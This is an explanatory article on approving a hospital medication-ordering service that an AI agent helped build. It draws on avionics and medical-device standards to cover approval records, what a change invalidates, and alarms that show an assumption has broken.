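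DO-297 is a standard for integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft functions share computers. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) describes four stages of acceptance: the module, the application, the whole system and its installation in the aircraft. A company can reuse acceptance from the first two stages but not from the last two. By the same logic, the hospital could reuse an audit of its dose calculator, but not another hospital's approval of a complete ordering service.

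European guidance is stricter about paperwork. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) rejects acceptance letters for software parts. It also defines a module's "usage domain", an exhaustive list of the conditions users must meet for the module to keep its guaranteed characteristics. The company applying for certification remains responsible for correct integration, whatever credit it receives for an earlier approval.

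The main software standard for medical devices is IEC 62304. It calls a component that was not developed for medical use "software of unknown provenance". Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* gives operating systems, databases and libraries as examples. According to MedDeviceGuide, the manufacturer must name the component's version, specify what the device needs it to do, and review its known defects for that use. These steps are not enough to approve a device, because the standard, IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), does not cover final validation and release. The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) recommends testing with the exact version that the device will use. It notes that a manufacturer using off-the-shelf software gives up control over how others develop and maintain it but remains responsible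 for the device.

| Sector | What the integrator must add | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Evidence that the supplier's assumptions hold in this car | The carmaker |
| Aircraft, reusable software | Checks of each assumption, the remaining work, and tests on the aircraft's computer | The company applying for certification |
| Aircraft, shared computers | Evidence that all the applications together respect each module's usage domain | The company applying for certification |
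| Medical devices | Requirements for the intended use, a review of known defects, and tests of the exact version | The device manufacturer |

Whether a hospital that builds its own service counts as a manufacturer depends on the country. The hospital should find out before going live, but it can use these methods either way.

### Rules for code that an agent wrote

The standards fit AI-written code less well. The draft scope for the second edition of IEC 62304, given in BSI's *Medical device software*, covers health software that contains AI and counts hospital information systems as health software. But it excludes the validation of software tools used in design, which might include coding agents, and doesn't mention AI-written code. The draft may still change, since IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that it was in committee in mid-2026 and might not be published until 2029.

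EASA's rule on tools for integrated avionics is a closer fit. A tool needs qualification if it could introduce an error or miss one, and nothing else would detect the problem. There are five levels of qualification, of which level 1 is the strictest. For the most critical systems, the levels work as follows:

| Use of the tool | Level | Hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the system | 1 | The coding agent |
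| It checks the system, and people skip other checks because of its results | 4 | An AI reviewer that replaces some human review |
| It checks the system, and people skip nothing else | 5 | An AI reviewer whose comments are an extra |

It's hard to see how a hospital could qualify a language model whose output varies from run to run. The practical alternative is to make sure that something else would detect the agent's errors. The approver should rely on the tests, the wrappers and human review, and not count the agent's reputation as evidence. The table also gives a reason for caution about AI reviewers, since the same reviewer needs more scrutiny once people start using its approval as a reason to skip work.

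### The approval record

The FAA's table of credit, assumptions and remaining work is a good model for the hospital. A supplier cannot claim full credit if the integrator still has work to do, even if the supplier has spelled out every step. The calculator's proof therefore receives only partial credit towards "the patient gets the right dose", because the hospital still has to supply the right weight, drug and concentration.

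The record should begin with the exact versions of the four components, the wrappers, the glue code and the dosing table. It should also name the model, the agent program and the instructions that produced the glue code. It should then list each assumption of use in its own row.

| Assumption of use | Evidence that it holds | What remains | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calculator receives kilograms, between 0.5 and 300 | The wrapper checks the unit and range; a weight of 154 pounds led to a delivery of 14 ml | A nurse may type pounds into a field marked "kg" | Head of nursing |
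| The weight is recent | The wrapper rejects old weights; the test child got 4 ml, not 2.4 ml | A patient's weight may change quickly within the limit | Medical director |
| The dosing rates are medically right | The chief pharmacist signed this version of the table | The table may contain a mistake | Medical director |
| The glue uses the right drug concentration | The pump delivered 14 ml at 10 mg per ml and 28 ml at 5 mg per ml | Someone may load the wrong bag | Chief pharmacist |
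| Each query carries the nurse's login | The glue's own account can't read records; the database refused a request for another ward | A nurse may open the wrong patient on the right ward | Head of nursing |
| A repeated request keeps its order number | The pump delivered one dose after a late confirmation | A nurse may close the form and start again | Medical director |
| The pumps run the audited software version | The equipment team compared the versions | Someone may borrow a pump from elsewhere | Head of medical equipment |

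The person in the last column accepts a risk to patients, so they should be able to change how the wards work or stop the service. Each person should sign and date their row. Similarly, the FAA asks for at least one manager's signature for each technical discipline in its acceptance letters for avionics components.

Whoever signs an approval should also give a reason that somebody can check later. "Low risk" is too vague to check, but if the reason is "the wards use only metric scales", whoever buys new scales can tell that the purchase affects the approval. Ariane's engineers had a reason for leaving the velocity variable unprotected, and it might have alarmed the Ariane 5 team if they had compared it with the new trajectory. The Lions report recommends giving such justifications the same attention as the code.

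Some rows may have no acceptable evidence yet. The wards still haven't decided how the service should treat a patient who changes beds while the order form is open. The approver could withhold approval until the wards decide, or approve a narrower use, such as one adult ward where staff use paper orders for any patient who is about to move. The service should enforce as many of these limits as it can, for example by refusing orders from other wards.

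### What a change invalidates

Approval applies to one combination of software and circumstances. Under the FAA's rules, any change to an accepted component invalidates its acceptance letter. The people responsible then do a change impact analysis to find which requirements, interfaces and tests the change affects, and whether it alters timing or memory use. If an integrator changes a component without its developer's help, the integrator becomes responsible for the component's compliance as well.

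When an off-the-shelf component changes, the FDA recommends a full regression test, in which the manufacturer reruns the tests for the whole system. The manufacturer can't see the new component's internal logic, so it can't be sure which other parts are unaffected. Rerunning everything also makes sense for the hospital if its tests take only a day or two. The impact analysis is still useful for finding tests that still need to be written.

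| Change | Evidence that still stands | Evidence that no longer counts | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of a component | Audits of the other components | The component's audit and the system's test results | An audit of the differences, the proof checker if there is a proof, the contract tests and the full test list |
| Regenerated glue code | All four audits, the contracts, the wrappers and the database permissions | Reviews and test results for the old glue | Human review, the full test list and the planted mistakes |
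| New model or agent program | Everything about code that is already running | Estimates of the agent's mistakes, tests of its hooks, and measurements of any AI reviewer that uses the model | Trials of the hooks, planted mistakes for the AI reviewer, and a close reading of the first new glue |
| New ward, drug or type of pump | Tests under the old conditions | The claim that the assumptions hold everywhere | Every row of the approval record, using the new conditions |

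A new component version can affect several interfaces. The database and the gateway are each part of three of the service's five interfaces, and the login provider and the calculator are each part of two. The approver should ask the six groups of questions from the seam inventory again for each interface that includes the updated component. For example, if the database changed how it marks a missing weight, the glue would still compile.

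A known vulnerability stays open while its security fix is being checked, so the hospital should decide in advance which tests are enough in an emergency. For the gateway, these might be the contract tests and the tests for the late confirmation and the forbidden drug, with the full list run within a week. Until then, the approval should be temporary.

When an agent regenerates glue code, it may change parts that nobody asked it to change, and earlier checks of those parts no longer apply. For example, someone might ask for a clearer error message and get a file with rewritten retry logic as well. The hospital can reduce this risk by asking the agent to edit the existing file instead of generating a new one, and then comparing the two versions line by line. It should also rerun the old tests instead of letting the agent write new ones.

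Evidence about the wrappers and database permissions stays valid longer, because the agent can't change them. EASA describes a similar property called composability, where adding an application doesn't invalidate what was already verified about the others. Composability depends on strong separation, so the hospital can't assume it for two pieces of glue code that write to the same record.

Switching to a new model for writing glue code doesn't change code that is already running, so the service can stay in use. But the next glue code may contain different mistakes, even outdated library calls that the old model no longer made. The supplier may also update a model without changing its name, so the hospital should request a fixed version if one is available and otherwise repeat a few standard trials before each job. If a model ran inside the service, a new model would count as a new component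 version.

The last row of the table is the Ariane case, in which nearly unchanged software was used on a different rocket. If the hospital extended the service to newborns, the range check would reject the weight of a premature baby under 0.5 kilograms, and staff would notice. A problem with a 30-day limit on the age of a weight measurement would be harder to notice. The limit may be fine for most adults, but a newborn can gain a quarter of its weight in that time, and no check would fail.

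Small changes can also add up. If five updates each slow the gateway by half a second, every one may look harmless when compared with the previous version. The approver should therefore compare each new version with the last one that went through the full test list.

### Signals that an assumption has broken

A wrong version number is the simplest warning sign. The FDA suggests that a medical device check its software versions and configuration when it starts and, if anything is wrong, warn the operator and shut down to a safe state. For aircraft with shared computers, the FAA strongly recommends automatic checks for incompatible versions and a warning that keeps the aircraft on the ground until someone fixes the problem.

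Shutting down is safe only if a safe state exists, as it does for an aircraft on the ground but didn't for Ariane 5 in flight. The hospital's service can refuse new orders if the wards have paper forms ready, but it shouldn't automatically stop an infusion that a patient needs. Lions recommends that a rocket's sensors keep sending their best estimate after an error. A dose calculator shouldn't do the same, because a guessed dose could be worse than a delay.

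Assumptions can also break without a version change. Suppose someone changes a setting so that the database stores weights in kilograms, but the glue code still converts from pounds. The system then treats a 70-kilogram patient as weighing about 32 kilograms. That weight passes the range check, so the patient gets 64 milligrams of the invented drug instead of 140.

A run of low weights would be much more suspicious. If 5% of the ward's adult patients weigh less than 50 kilograms, the chance that three unrelated patients all do is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. With the faulty conversion, everyone who weighs less than about 110 kilograms would appear to be below 50. An alarm set off by three different patients in a row with recorded weights below 50 kilograms would therefore go off quickly and rarely by mistake. By then, two or three patients might already have had the wrong dose, so the alarm can't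 replace the test before approval.

| Assumption | Signal that it may have broken | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone runs the approved versions | A version or setting differs from the approval record | Refuse new orders |
| The glue converts weights correctly | Three different adults in a row appear to weigh less than 50 kg | Hold the orders and weigh a patient |
| The database checks each nurse's permissions | A daily test request for a fictional patient on another ward succeeds | Block access to records |
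| The gateway confirms orders within 5 seconds | Confirmations start to take more than 4.5 seconds | Call the supplier before orders start to fail |
| Each order leads to one delivery | The order records, the gateway's log and the pumps' logs don't match | Check the patient, then suspend new orders |
| The dosing table is the signed version | The file differs from the one that the chief pharmacist signed | Refuse new orders |

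The 4.5-second limit warns staff while the service still works. It leaves a margin of 10%, and the FAA lists a timing margin falling below 10% as an example of a change that could affect safety. Comparing the three logs would expose double deliveries, failed saves and a stand-in gateway that confirms orders without sending them. The comparison program should read the pumps' logs directly, not through the glue code.

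The alarms also need their own channel. Ariane's main computer treated a diagnostic message as flight data, and glue code could similarly treat an error as a delivered volume if the gateway reported it as a number in that field.

When an alarm turns out to be real, the hospital should tell the component's supplier, because other users may have the same problem. The FAA requires integrators who follow its reuse method to report problems in service to both the developer and the regulator, and it requires developers to keep a list of everyone who uses the component. The approval record should also name someone who can suspend the service at any hour, so that if a pump delivers a drug twice overnight, staff can stop new orders without first having to find the approver.
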